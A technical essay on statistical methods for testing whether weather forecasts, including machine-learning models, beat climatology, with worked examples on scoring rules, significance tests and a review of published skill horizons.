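Tippett (2008), in *Comment on “The Discrete Brier and Ranked Probability Skill Scores”*, proved that D is climatology's expected score divided by the number of ensemble members. With three equally likely categories, that score is 4/9, so D is 0.044 for ten members.

Tippett also found that this correction is exact only for reliable ensembles. It overestimates the skill of overconfident ensembles, and for very overconfident ones its error is larger than the uncorrected score's. Overconfidence is common at long lead times, so the correction can hide the failures that testers are looking for. Jolliffe and Stephenson note that some forecasts without skill have a positive expected score against such a reference.

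For example, suppose that an event happens 5% of the time and all ten members always forecast that it won't. The Brier score is 0.05. Full climatology scores 0.0475, so the skill score is −0.05. The debiased reference scores 0.0475 × 1.1 = 0.05225, which raises the skill score to +0.04. The fair Brier score correctly leaves the skill score against full climatology at −0.05, because its correction is zero when all members agree. Testers should use fair scores instead of weakening the reference.

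Whether to correct the score for ensemble size depends on what is being tested. Weigel and colleagues describe the uncorrected score as a measure of the raw forecasts and the debiased one as a measure of the underlying system. *Ensemble forecasts*, a documentation page for the scoring software scoringrules, recommends the ordinary score by default because people usually have to decide from the members they have. If a provider turns ten members directly into probabilities, users receive the sampling noise too, so the minimum requirement should be tested with the ordinary score against full climatology. If the forecasts fail, the fair score shows how much of the shortfall the provider could remove with more members.

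Ferro and colleagues also show how to estimate the score at another ensemble size. To go from m members to M, testers subtract E(M − m)/(2Mm) from the CRPS. For an ensemble without information in Chicago, E is about 12.4°F, and going from 11 members to 51 lowers the expected CRPS from 6.8 to 6.3°F. This adjustment helps when a system's available reforecasts have fewer members than the forecasts it issues.

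### Skill scores that are not proper

Dividing a proper score by climatology's score can make it improper. If an event has a climatological probability of 20%, climatology's Brier score is 0.64 when the event happens and 0.04 when it doesn't. If testers calculate a skill score for each case and average them, a forecaster who believes the chance is 50% gets the best expected result by stating 6%, because dividing by 0.04 instead of 0.64 gives squared errors on days without the event sixteen times the weight of those on days with it.

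Averaging the scores before dividing nearly removes this incentive, and what remains shrinks as the number of cases grows. The Joint Working Group's guide lists the ranked probability skill score as strictly proper but the Brier skill score as not strictly proper. These listings can't both be right, because the two scores are the same when there are only two categories.

The difference between the two average scores avoids the problem completely. The forecaster can't affect climatology's score, so subtracting it leaves a proper score proper. *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) describes Winkler's skill score as a variant of this difference. Winkler's score divides each difference by the improvement that a perfect forecast on the same side of climatology would have made, so climatology scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1. In the example, the divisor is 0.64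 for any forecast of 20% or more and 0.04 for any lower one. A forecast of 50% scores (0.64 − 0.25) ÷ 0.64 = +0.61 if the event happens and (0.04 − 0.25) ÷ 0.64 = −0.33 if it doesn't.

The forecaster does best under this score by stating 50%. But the unequal divisors give far more weight to forecasts below 20%, so the average can differ in sign from the plain difference. Testers can use the plain difference to decide whether a system is at least as good as climatology, and use the ordinary skill score only to report the size of the difference.

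### Scoring single-valued forecasts

A single value has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error. If Chicago's Christmas highs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 11°F, the full climatological distribution has an average CRPS of 6.2°F. Forecasting the climatological average as a single value gives an average absolute error of 8.8°F. A system that issues single values with an average absolute error of 7.5°F beats the climatological average but not the full distribution, so testers need to say which one they compared it with.

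Testers also need to know which value the forecaster meant to give. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, simulated forecasts that used the same information but stated either the mean, the median or the 90th percentile. The mean had the lowest squared error, the median the lowest absolute error and the 90th percentile the lowest quantile score. Machine-learning models are often trained on squared error, which can give them an advantage over physical models when testers compare the two on that score.

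To avoid this, Gneiting and colleagues convert each model's single values into distributions. They use all the forecasts and outcomes in the test period to find the distributions with the lowest average CRPS. The only restriction is that a higher forecast value can't lead to a lower distribution. They call this average the potential CRPS.

This measure can't rate forecasts as worse than climatology when the reference is the distribution of all outcomes in the test period. The method can assign that distribution to every forecast, and it uses others only if that improves the average CRPS. The skill score therefore lies between 0 and 1. A three-day example shows how poor forecasts can be and still score in this range.

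| Day | Forecast | Outcome | Fitted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60°F | 30°F | 30°F for certain |
| 2 | 70°F | 40°F | 35 or 40°F, equally likely |
| 3 | 80°F | 35°F | 35 or 40°F, equally likely |

The forecasts are wrong by 35°F on average, yet their potential CRPS is 0.8°F, compared with 2.2°F for the distribution of the three outcomes, and the skill score is +0.63. The method uses only the order of the forecasts, so it removes their bias, and with only three cases it also fits random variation. Gneiting and colleagues used about 730 forecasts at each location, which makes fitting random variation much less of a problem.

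As they point out, the score can be negative against a seasonally varying climatology, because the fitted distributions depend on the forecast value but not the date. But it measures how much information someone could have extracted from the forecasts afterwards, not how good they were as issued. It is useful for comparing models. For ECMWF's main single forecast, it came close to the CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble, though it was slightly too low one day ahead and too high seven and ten days ahead.

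For a test against climatology, the conversion has to use only earlier forecasts and outcomes. Testers can fit the distributions to past years, apply them to the next year's forecasts and score the results. These distributions can score worse than climatology, and a provider could have issued them at the time.

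## Running the test at each lead time

Near the lead time at which the system loses its skill, its average score is nearly equal to climatology's. Much of the testing therefore involves deciding whether a small difference reflects forecast quality or luck.

### The procedure

1. Before seeing any results, fix the variables, regions, averaging periods, lead times and score. Also fix the margin, which is the largest shortfall against climatology that will still count as a pass. Testers who choose these afterwards can usually find a combination that gives the answer they want.
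2. Pair each forecast with the climatological reference for the same start date, place and lead time, and score both against the same observation. If either score is missing, leave out the case.
3. Subtract the system's score from climatology's. With scores for which lower is better, a positive difference means that the system did better.
4. For each start date, average the differences over the region, weighting each grid point by the area it represents. On a regular grid of latitude and longitude, the weight is proportional to the cosine of the latitude, so a point at 60°N counts half as much as one on the equator.
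5. Average the results over all start dates. To report a skill score, divide this average by climatology's average score for the same cases. This gives one minus the ratio of the average scores. Don't calculate a skill score for each case and average those.
6. Calculate confidence bounds that allow for the correlation between successive forecasts.
7. Plot the average difference and its bounds against lead time, with lines at zero and at the margin.
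8. Repeat the test for each season and region chosen in step 1.

The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research warns that testers need to take care when combining some scores across periods. If the root-mean-square error is 6°F in one month and 12°F in the next, the figure for both months is about 9.5°F, not 9°F, because testers have to average the squared errors before taking the square root.

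Step 8 matters because a global average can hide regions where forecasts are worse than climatology. Suppose climatology is equally accurate everywhere, and a system has a skill score of +0.05 over 70% of the globe and −0.08 over the other 30%. Its global skill score is about +0.01, although users in that 30% would do better with climatology.

### Why the differences are paired and averaged first

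Taking differences removes much of the variation that the system and climatology share, such as the bad scores both get on very unusual days. If each set of scores has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the correlation between them is 0.95, the differences have a standard deviation of only about 0.09. Comparing two unpaired sets would require twenty times as many forecasts for the same precision.

Averaging over the region before running the test leaves one number for each start date. A grid with points every 1.5 degrees has about 11,000 points north of 20°N, but neighbouring points have much the same weather, so they amount to far fewer than 11,000 independent tests. *The effective number of spatial degrees of freedom of a time-varying field* (1999) connects this problem to the similar one in time, where successive values share some information.

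The scores are still correlated in time after the averaging. If a system does well because it has captured a persistent weather pattern, it will probably do well again a few days later. Jarman and Smith (2018) show this correlation in *Quantifying the predictability of a predictand* by shuffling the scores of simulated forecasts. Averages of 16 successive scores had a variance of 0.15 in the original order and 0.05 after shuffling. Each run of 16 scores was therefore equivalent to only about five independent ones, although this estimate comes from eight runs.

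Testers should measure the correlation in the score differences, because correlation in the weather is an unreliable guide to the size of the problem. Jarman and Smith give one example in which the outcomes are correlated but the scores are not, and another of the reverse.

### Better, worse or no worse

*The Forecast Skill Horizon* used 107 start dates, two a week for about a year. Suppose a tester scores another system on the same number of start dates and scales the scores so that climatology averages 1. At one lead time, the system scores better than climatology by 0.02 on average, a skill score of +0.02. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the correlation between each difference and the next is 0.4.

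If the 107 differences were independent, the standard error of their average would be 0.10 ÷ √107, or 0.0097. The average would be 2.1 standard errors above zero, which most testers would call significant. When the correlation between successive values is r and dies away steadily, the effective sample size is

effective sample size = n × (1 − r) ÷ (1 + r)

The effective sample size here is 107 × 0.6 ÷ 1.4, or about 46. The standard error rises to 0.0148, and the ratio, known as t, falls from 2.1 to 1.4. A one-sided test at the 95% level requires a t of at least about 1.7, so the tester can't conclude that the system is better than climatology.

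The one-sided 95% lower bound on the average difference is 0.02 − 1.68 × 0.0148, or about −0.005. The matching upper bound is about +0.045. The table shows the conclusions from these bounds when the margin is 0.01.

| Claim | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Better than climatology | Lower bound above 0 | Not shown |
| Worse than climatology | Upper bound below 0 | Not shown |
| No worse than climatology by more than 0.01 | Lower bound above −0.01 | Shown |

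Only a test of the last claim, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test, checks the minimum requirement. An ideal forecast only ties with climatology at long lead times, so it would fail a test that required proof that it was better. *The Forecast Skill Horizon* required this proof, so its horizons show where the evidence of an advantage ends, not where forecasts become worse than climatology.

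Accepting every system that isn't proved worse has the opposite fault, because a provider can pass by testing too few forecasts. Suppose a provider tests ten independent forecasts and finds an average difference of −0.05, with the same standard deviation of 0.10. The upper bound is +0.01, so the tester can't show that the system is worse. But the lower bound is −0.11, so the system is far from meeting a margin of 0.01. The correct result is "undecided", and the provider needs more forecasts before certifying that lead time.

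The margin can't be zero, because a system that ties with climatology would then pass only about one time in twenty. One way to choose it is by how much users would lose. Under the Brier score, a skill score of −0.01 means that users with evenly spread cost-loss ratios lose 1% of what perfect forecasts would have saved them. The CRPS also penalizes small ensembles. A sound 51-member ensemble with no information left has an expected CRPS skill score of −0.02, so it should fail a test with a margin of 0.01.

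### Other ways to allow for correlation

The formula for effective sample size uses only the correlation between neighbouring differences. A more general method, common in economics, is the test that Diebold and Mariano proposed in 1995. Its statistic is

statistic = average difference ÷ √(V ÷ n)

V is the variance of the differences plus twice the sum of their covariances at separations of 1 to h − 1 forecasts, where h is the lead time counted in intervals between forecasts. For forecasts issued twice a week for 21 days ahead, h is 6. The sum stops at h − 1 because, in theory, the errors of optimal forecasts are uncorrelated beyond that separation.

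Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, describe a standard correction for small samples. It multiplies the statistic by

√((n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1) ÷ n) ÷ n)

and compares the result with a t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. If the correlation in the example falls from 0.4 to 0.16, 0.064 and so on, the statistic is 1.36 before the correction and 1.29 after it. To test whether the system is no worse by more than 0.01, the tester adds 0.01 to the average difference. The corrected statistic is then 1.93, which exceeds the required 1.66, so the system passes as before.

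With long lead times and few forecasts, V can be negative, and the statistic then can't be calculated. For forecasts six steps ahead, Harvey and colleagues found that this happened in about 20% of simulations with 16 forecasts and over 40% with eight. Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative V as zero, but any difference then automatically becomes significant. A cautious tester can instead treat the claim as not shown. In the simulations, a test by Coroneo and Iacone, which keeps the estimate of V positive, performed best overall.

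The block bootstrap does not require a formula for V. The tester randomly draws blocks of successive start dates from the record, with replacement, until there are 107 dates, and calculates the average difference. After 10,000 repetitions, the lower bound is the 5th percentile of these averages. All the grid points and lead times for a start date should stay together, so the resampled data keep their correlations in space and between lead times.

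The ordinary bootstrap draws single dates, which destroys the correlation in time. Gilleland, in *Bootstrap methods for statistical inference*, says the standard method is inappropriate for comparing two forecasts of a continuous variable. *Testing the tests* notes that model output is rarely independent in time and that competing forecasts of the same weather may be correlated. Taking differences accounts for the correlation between forecasts, and drawing blocks of dates preserves most of the correlation in time.

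Blocks still break the correlation at their edges. In the example, blocks of eight start dates, or four weeks, would make the standard error about 6% too small. Longer blocks reduce this error, but the record of 107 dates contains only 13 separate blocks of eight, so the blocks can't be made much longer. No method can make one year of forecasts as informative as several. If that year had a strong El Niño, the result may not apply to years without one.

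### How many forecasts are enough

An experiment with ECMWF's forecasting system shows how easily chance can look like a real difference. It compared 1,885 pairs of forecasts over two and a half years, from two versions that differed only in the number of parallel processors running the model. That difference made the forecasts diverge but did not make either version better.

Dividing the results into blocks of 60 forecasts gave 124 roughly independent tests. At the 95% level, about six should have shown a significant difference by chance. Ordinary t-tests gave 14, but widening the confidence intervals by 22% to allow for correlation in time reduced the number to six.

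In another part of the experiment, removing one of seven similar satellite instruments increased forecast errors five days ahead by about 0.5%. Detecting a change of that size takes 424 forecasts, or 674 if the tester makes four independent comparisons. Detecting a 0.2% change takes around 3,000. At ten days ahead, even 1,000 forecasts are too few to detect a 0.5% change.

These numbers are for a comparison of two versions of one model and don't carry over directly to a comparison with climatology. They can also change with the model. In later tests at higher resolution, the standard deviation of the score differences was about twice as large, which would require nearly four times as many forecasts. Testers therefore need to estimate it from their own score differences.

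Simple corrections may also be too small at long lead times. Eight to ten days ahead, a calculation from the first two correlations implied that the intervals needed little widening, but the processor experiment showed that they needed to be about 20% wider. Weak correlations that last for many days may explain the difference.

The system in the example with 107 start dates passed partly because it had a small measured advantage. If its true average only tied with climatology, and the standard deviation and correlation stayed the same, it would need about 1,400 start dates for an 80% chance of meeting the margin of 0.01. At two start dates a week, that would take nearly 14 years. A margin of 0.02 would require about 360 start dates.

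Reforecasts can supply these numbers without a long wait. In 2012, ECMWF ran them once a week for each of the previous 20 years, which gives about 1,040 start dates. If the correlation between dates half a week apart is 0.4 and shrinks by the same factor with each further half week, it is 0.16 between dates a week apart. The 1,040 reforecasts would then provide more independent information than the 1,400 forecasts. But each reforecast had only five members, so testers would have to adjust the scores for ensemble size.

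A cautious forecast, which returns almost to climatology when it has little information, needs far fewer cases because its score differences are always close to zero. If their standard deviation were 0.02 instead of 0.10, about 60 start dates would be enough for the margin of 0.01. Providers of such forecasts can therefore more easily prove that they meet the requirement.

Testing each season separately would leave about 27 of the 107 start dates in each test, with an effective sample size of 11 or 12. An average advantage of 0.02 would then have a lower bound of about −0.03, so no season would pass even if all four had the same advantage as the whole year.

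### Testing many lead times

A provider who wants to certify every lead time needs each one to pass at the 95% level, but doesn't need to correct for the number of tests. If the system is truly worse than the margin allows in week five, it can be certified for all six weeks only if week five passes by mistake, which has a probability of at most 5%. Testing the other weeks doesn't raise that probability.

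A good system can easily fail a test that requires it to pass every week. If it has an 80% chance of passing in each of six weeks and the results are independent, it has only a 26% chance of passing in all six. The chance is higher when results for neighbouring weeks are positively correlated, as they usually are.

A tester who picks one lead time from many and claims the system fails there must correct for the number of lead times tested. Suppose a system ties with climatology at 20 lead times and the tests are independent. At the 95% confidence level, there is a 64% chance that at least one lead time will wrongly appear worse than climatology. The Šidák correction lowers the error rate for each test to 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.26%, which keeps the overall chance of a false claim at 5%. A provider who tests 20 lead times and advertises skill at the best one needs the same correction.

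Neighbouring lead times aren't independent, so this correction can be too strict. In the ECMWF experiment, score differences were correlated across four or five days of lead time in the medium range, and days 3 to 10 contained only about two independent tests for each hemisphere. Counting all 20 lead times as independent is safe but makes real failures harder to prove. Because of the correlation, several small positive differences in a row are also weak evidence of skill. The processor experiment produced consistent runs of three or four days by chance.

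If the provider only needs to know how far ahead to issue forecasts, the tester can start with the shortest lead time and stop at the first that doesn't pass. This needs no correction for multiple testing either, because the tester can't certify any bad lead time without wrongly passing the shortest bad one. But if forecasts become good again at longer lead times, the tester will miss those lead times.

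### The same comparison in economics

Economists compare forecasts of growth and inflation with the variable's long-run average, the equivalent of climatology. According to *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?* (2007), meteorologists generally don't report forecasts beyond the lead time at which they add nothing to climatology, apart from experimental ones. The consumer rain forecasts that Bickel and colleagues tested in the same decade were an exception.

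Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, developed formal tests for the longest useful lead time. Their null hypothesis is that the forecast's mean squared error is at least as large as the variance of the outcomes, meaning that the forecast is no better than the average. They test each lead time in turn, beginning with the shortest, and stop at the first one where they can't reject this hypothesis. From that lead time on, the forecast may be equal to the average or worse, or the sample may be too small to reveal its skill.

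The ordinary Diebold–Mariano test works badly when a forecast has no information left. The forecast may then be almost identical to the long-run average, and the remaining differences come mainly from errors in estimating the forecasting model and the average, so the test statistic no longer follows its usual distribution. The table shows how often each test found an advantage in one set of simulations, where forecasts one step ahead contained information and forecasts further ahead contained none.

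| Test | One step ahead, 50 forecasts | One step ahead, 100 forecasts | Two steps ahead, 50 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Diebold–Mariano | 12% | 20% | 1% |
| Adjusted Diebold–Mariano | 71% | 83% | 13% |
| Regression | 61% | 81% | 4% |

The last column should be about 5%. The ordinary test usually missed the real advantage, and the adjusted test too often found an advantage where there was none. The benchmark in these tests was the average of the test period, which nobody could have known in advance. The journal version, *How far can we forecast?* (2021), adds a comparison with the recursive mean, which is updated as new data arrive.

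The regression test fits a straight line that predicts the outcome from the forecast and checks whether the slope is above zero. It is fairly reliable in small samples, but it tests whether the forecast contains information, not whether the issued values beat the average. With 100 independent cases, the single model run with a correlation of 0.3 and a skill score of −0.40 would clearly pass, even though it falls far short of the minimum requirement.

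The two approaches gave different results for some real forecasts. *The trouble with predictions* (Breitung and Knüppel, 2018), a summary of the work, reports results for the average of many professional forecasts, mostly from 1996 to 2016. Forecasts of Italian economic growth were useful up to one quarter ahead under the squared-error test and up to five quarters ahead under the regression test. For France, the limits were two and four quarters. Across the seven large economies and the euro area, the median limit for growth was one and a half quarters under the squared-error test and two under the regression test. For consumer prices, it was three quarters under both.

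The longer limit for consumer prices doesn't mean they were easier to forecast, because the growth figures covered one quarter at a time and the price figures covered a whole year. A forecast of the yearly change for the next quarter already includes two or three quarters of known data, which the long-run average ignores. Breitung and Knüppel conclude that skill three quarters ahead on the yearly measure may be equivalent to skill in only the current quarter on the quarterly measure.

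Weather forecasts averaged over long periods can mislead in a similar way. *The Forecast Skill Horizon* labels each average by the middle of its period, so a 16-day average with a lead time of eight days begins on the day of issue. Such a forecast could beat climatology because of its first week, even if its second week were worse than climatology. Testers should state the first and last day of each period and score the later days separately.

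## How far ahead forecasting systems have beaten climatology

Published estimates of how far ahead forecasts beat climatology range from zero, for rain in parts of Africa, to about four months, for near-surface temperature in one recent machine-learning model. Some of this range is real, because temperature is easier to forecast than rain. The rest comes from how the testers corrected the forecasts, chose the reference and decided where skill ended.

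### ECMWF's ensemble in 2012–13

*The Forecast Skill Horizon* evaluates forecasts of winds, temperatures and pressure-surface heights well above the ground, up to 32 days ahead. Buizza and Leutbecher removed the ensemble's average error, which they estimated from 500 past forecasts for each start date, and then compared the corrected ensemble's CRPS with climatology's. Their horizon is the lead time at which the ensemble's advantage, averaged over 107 start dates, stops being significant at the 99% level.

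Most horizons for conditions at a single moment were between 16 and 24 days, which is within one standard deviation of the average of 36 results. The horizon was 15.5 days for the west–east wind south of 20°S at a pressure of 850 hPa (about 1.5 km above sea level), and more than 32 days for the broadest temperature patterns at the same level north of 20°N. Earlier estimates, based on Edward Lorenz's work in the 1960s, had put the limit at about two weeks.

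Each extra day of averaging added about half a day to the horizon. Some of that gain comes from labelling each average by the middle of its period, since the average then includes days before its label, which are easier to forecast. But the labelling doesn't explain all of the gain, because forecasts of averages also had more skill than forecasts of single moments did on average.

The horizons also depend on the number of forecasts. To compare seasons, Buizza and Leutbecher repeated the test with only 28 start dates. For the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface (about 5.5 km up) north of 20°N, 28 dates spread over the whole year gave a horizon of 18.5 days, compared with 21 or 22 days from all 107. For eight-day averages, the horizon fell from at least 26 days to 19.5. The forecasting system was the same, but with fewer forecasts its advantage stopped being significant at a shorter lead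 time. The seasonal horizons, such as 18.5 days for the northern winter and 16 for the summer, are therefore comparable only with each other.

### Raw and corrected forecasts

*The Forecast Skill Horizon* also gives some results without the correction for average error. The table shows the horizons, in days, for temperature at 850 hPa.

| Region | Single moment, corrected | Single moment, raw | Eight-day average, corrected | Eight-day average, raw |
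|---|---|---|---|---|
| North of 20°N | 23 | 19.5 | Over 28 | 21.5 |
| Tropics | 22 | 12.5 | Over 28 | 6.5 |
| South of 20°S | 16.5 | 16.5 | 25 | 18.5 |

In the tropics, the correction added more than nine days for single moments and over three weeks for eight-day averages. Without the correction, averaging made the tropical forecasts fall behind climatology sooner, because it removes much of the weather's random variation but none of the model's bias. Suppose a model is always 0.5°C too warm, and the temperature has a standard deviation of 1°C at single moments and 0.6°C over eight days. The squared bias is then 25% of climatology's mean squared error for single moments but 69% for eight-day averages.

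More recent ECMWF forecasts of temperature and sea-level pressure also beat climatology only after correction. In *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026) scored forecasts from 2016 to 2024 for days 19–25 and 26–32, using the ranked probability skill score for five categories that are equally likely under climatology. The raw forecasts were worse than climatology. After ECMWF's standard correction, which takes the category boundaries from the model's own past forecasts, the skill scores were +0.07 to +0.10 for temperature and +0.06 to +0.11 for pressure.

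Rauba and colleagues report the widest gap between systems in the recent literature. They compared GEM-2, their machine-learning model, with GEFS, the main American ensemble, using forecasts from October 2020 to June 2025. Measured by CRPS, GEM-2 beat climatology for 30 to 40 days on daily rain and wind. For seven-day averages, it did so for 40 to 50 days on rain and 50 to 60 on wind. Its skill for near-surface temperature reached zero only near the end of the 126-day forecasts. GEFS typically fell below climatology after one to two weeks for near-surface conditions.

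Rauba and colleagues describe no bias correction for GEFS, and say that they left the physics-based ensembles in their operational configurations. For time-averaged minimum temperature, rain and wind, GEFS was often worse than climatology even one week ahead. Averages from the uncorrected tropical forecasts also became worse than climatology early, which suggests that bias is at least partly responsible. The comparison is therefore a fair guide for users of raw GEFS output, but it doesn't show how far ahead a corrected GEFS would beat climatology.

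GEFS's small ensemble is a lesser handicap. It has 31 members, while GEM-2 and the climatological reference had 200 each. Under the ordinary CRPS, that difference would lower GEFS's skill score by about 0.03 at long lead times, which is too little to explain results that Rauba and colleagues call "substantially worse" than climatology.

They also warn that their horizons depend on the climatological reference, which they did not try to optimise. This matters more for GEM-2 than for GEFS, because GEM-2's skill fell quickly for the first 10 to 15 days and then very slowly. If a skill score falls by only 0.01 every ten days, using a reference with a 1% lower error makes the score reach zero about ten days earlier. GEFS's skill reached zero early, while it was still falling fast, so a slightly different reference would hardly change its horizon.

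### Rain

Correction has improved rain forecasts less than temperature forecasts. Vogel and colleagues tested rain forecasts for northern tropical Africa in the monsoon seasons of 2007 to 2014, with more than 21,000 pairs of forecasts and gauge readings per season. For ECMWF, the one-day totals covered hours 6 to 30 of the forecast. The table shows ECMWF's CRPS skill scores, calculated from the average scores over the eight seasons. The corrected forecasts use Bayesian model averaging, which turns the ensemble members into a weighted mixture of distributions fitted to recent forecasts and outcomes.

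| Region | One-day total, raw | One-day total, corrected | Five-day total, raw | Five-day total, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Sahel | −0.20 | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| East Sahel | −0.26 | 0.00 | −0.19 | +0.02 |
| Guinea Coast | −0.32 | +0.02 | −0.19 | +0.01 |

For one-day totals, the raw ensemble was worse than climatology in every region and season. The other eight ensembles were also worse than climatology before correction, some by much more.

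Comparing a single gauge with the average over a model's grid box puts raw forecasts at a disadvantage. But they also failed to beat climatology when compared with satellite estimates averaged over areas of 5° by 2°, where this problem is much smaller. The corrected forecasts had skill scores of +0.06 to +0.11 over those areas, so the ensemble contained some information about rain over large regions. The satellite estimates were slightly too dry, which made forecasts that were too wet look worse. Most of the ensembles improved during the study, and these results are more than ten years old.

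Guan and colleagues report that the standard correction removed what little skill ECMWF's global rain forecasts had for 2016 to 2024, lowering the skill score from about +0.02 for the raw forecasts to close to zero. It also reduced skill in forecasting extreme rain around recorded floods, from between +0.04 and +0.06 to near zero. The flood results are weaker evidence because they cover only times and areas in which a flood occurred, and choosing cases this way can favour a forecast that is too wet.

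### The AI Weather Quest

ECMWF launched the AI Weather Quest, a forecasting competition, in 2025. Teams submit forecasts every week before anyone knows the outcome, so they can't adjust them to the results. They give probabilities for the same two weeks and five categories that Guan and colleagues used. The forecasts cover temperature and rain over land, and sea-level pressure over the globe.

In the first season, from September to November 2025, the corrected rain forecasts of all six national and international forecasting centres in the comparison were worse than climatology, but combining the six gave positive skill. The combination scored about 0.03 for rain in the first of the two weeks and 0.02 in the second, while Guan and colleagues, whose entry won, scored 0.06 to 0.07. The competition's score isn't adjusted for ensemble size, so some of the combination's advantage over the single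 centres may come from having more members.

A season has only 13 weekly forecasts, so a small negative score for one centre could be bad luck. Six negative scores are stronger evidence, but they aren't independent, because all the centres were forecasting the same weather. The winning entry combined two machine-learning corrections of ECMWF's ensemble. It was the only entry among 37 teams to beat the six-centre combination for all three variables in the following season.

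*AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 29 weeks from August 2025 to February 2026. The machine-learning model, which ECMWF developed for forecasts up to six weeks ahead, had about the same average skill as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The physics-based ensemble did better for temperature, and the machine-learning model did significantly better for rain in the first of the two forecast weeks. In that week, the machine-learning model beat climatology over most of the globe, but it was worse than climatology for temperature in the deep tropics and for rain in scattered land areas.

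Schloer and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling single weeks, which makes the intervals too narrow if the scores are correlated from week to week. They caution that six months is a short test.

Warming can also raise the temperature scores. The competition takes its category boundaries from the previous 20 years, a period whose midpoint is about ten years ago. Suppose a place has since warmed by 0.3°C and its weekly temperatures have a standard deviation of 1°C, as they might in the tropics. A forecaster who knew only the new frequencies of the five categories would have a skill score of about +0.05. With a standard deviation of 3°C, the score would be less than +0.01.

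*S2S-JEPA* (2026), which tests another machine-learning model on 102 forecasts from December 2023 to November 2025, avoids this problem. It also uses five categories, but subtracts a straight-line trend from both the forecast and observed temperatures before setting the category boundaries. This should give lower skill than a test that leaves the warming in, even for the same forecasts. GEM-2's temperature results may also include some skill from warming, although its reference favours recent years.

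### Single values and probabilities

A system's single-value forecasts can beat climatology even when its probability forecasts don't. In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) found this in forecasts of the date when the monsoon rains begin in different parts of India. Farmers use this date to decide when to plant. They compared forecasts from six machine-learning models and ECMWF's physics-based model with rain gauge records, without correcting the forecasts for bias.

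Most models beat the historical average date at lead times of up to 15 days, with an average error about two days smaller in central India. At 16 to 30 days, their errors were generally similar to climatology's or larger. Some ensembles, including ECMWF's and Google's NeuralGCM, gave better probabilities than climatology up to about 20 days ahead. Masiwal and colleagues also report positive Brier skill for these two across all lead times from 1 to 30 days, but a combined score can be positive even if the forecasts have no skill in the last ten days.

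FuXi-S2S, a machine-learning model for forecasts up to 42 days ahead, gave the most contradictory results. Its 15-day forecasts had a smaller average error than climatology and fewer misses and false alarms. But their Brier skill score was negative, which means their probabilities were worse than climatology's. The model could have helped a user who needed a single date, but it might have hurt a farmer who planted only when the stated probability was high enough.

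This result is based on only three years that the developers had not used for training. The central region has about ten grid cells, each with one monsoon onset a year, so the three years included only about 30 local onsets, and neighbouring cells often have similar weather. Masiwal and colleagues suggest that the contradiction may come from the small sample or from ensemble members that are too similar to one another.

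FuXi-S2S did better in a test on 2004 to 2021, but most of those years were in its training data. Climatology was also easier to beat in that period, because its ranked probability score was about 0.75, compared with 0.5 in 2019 to 2024, when the onset dates were closer to normal. A model that scored 0.5 in both periods would have a skill score of +0.33 in the first and 0 in the second. Skill can therefore change between two periods because the weather changed.

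The reference for single values can also be much weaker than the one for probabilities. In *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, Buizza and Leutbecher compared the full ensemble with a climatological distribution, but compared a single run of the model with one past year picked at random, which is much easier to beat. For the height of the 500 hPa surface south of 20°S, the horizon was 19 days for the ensemble and 21.5 days for the single run, but because the references differ, this doesn't show that the single run was better.

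*VistaCast* (Hou and Wang, 2026) compared single forecasts in 2022 with the climatological average. The errors of Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, two well-known machine-learning models, grew quickly after two weeks and soon exceeded climatology's. The models' developers had published forecasts only up to 7 and 10 days ahead, and the test extended them to 44 days by feeding each forecast back into the model. The test shows that nobody should extend these models this way without correction, but they were accurate in the first week.

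Errors larger than climatology's are only weak evidence that a model is faulty, because even a good single run eventually has errors about 41% larger than those of the climatological average. A larger excess would point to bias or instability. This test used the 1981 to 2010 average as its reference, which was already out of date by 2022. Against a more recent average, the models would probably have become worse than climatology sooner.

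### Why the horizons are not directly comparable

Some published limits are not based on a comparison with climatology. Schloer and colleagues report that their model stays skilful for 33 days, compared with 25 for ECMWF's physics-based model, in forecasting the cloud pattern of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of cloud and rain that moves slowly eastwards around the tropics. They count forecasts as skilful while their correlation with the outcomes is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.5, forecasts with the best straight-line correction still have a mean squared error 25% lower than climatology's, a skill score of +0.25. Corrected forecasts could therefore beat climatology beyond 33 days, while uncorrected forecasts with a large bias could do worse than climatology before then.

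The tests that do use climatology differ in several other ways.

| Test | Variables | Correction of the forecasts | Years in the reference | How the test identifies the end of skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Forecast Skill Horizon* | Wind, temperature and pressure-surface height above the ground | Average error removed | Previous 20 | Advantage no longer significant at the 99% level |
| Vogel and colleagues | Rain totals over one to five days | Raw and corrected versions | Previous 30 for gauges | Skill scores for fixed periods |
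| Rauba and colleagues | Mostly weather near the surface | None described | Previous 50, recent years favoured | Average skill score reaches zero |
| AI Weather Quest | Weekly temperature, rain and pressure | Standard correction for the six centres, teams' own methods for the rest | Previous 20 | Skill scores for two fixed weeks |
| Hou and Wang | Daily wind, temperature, humidity and pressure-surface height | None for Pangu-Weather and GraphCast | 1981–2010 | Average error exceeds climatology's |

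The two studies also define lead time differently. Rauba and colleagues measure it to the start of the averaging period, while Buizza and Leutbecher measure it to the middle. A seven-day average with a lead time of 20 days therefore begins on day 20 in the first study and on day 16.5 in the second.

The rule for deciding where skill ends can matter as much as the quality of the forecasts. Suppose a system's skill score starts at 0.5 and halves every five days, so it never quite reaches zero. If the score differences vary as much as in the earlier example with 107 start dates, and are equally correlated in time, the same system has these horizons:

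| Rule | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 28 start dates spread over one year, 99% level | 17 days |
| 107 start dates in one year, 99% level | 19 days |
| 107 start dates in one year, 95% level | 22 days |
| 535 start dates over five years, 99% level | 25 days |
| Average skill score reaches zero | None |

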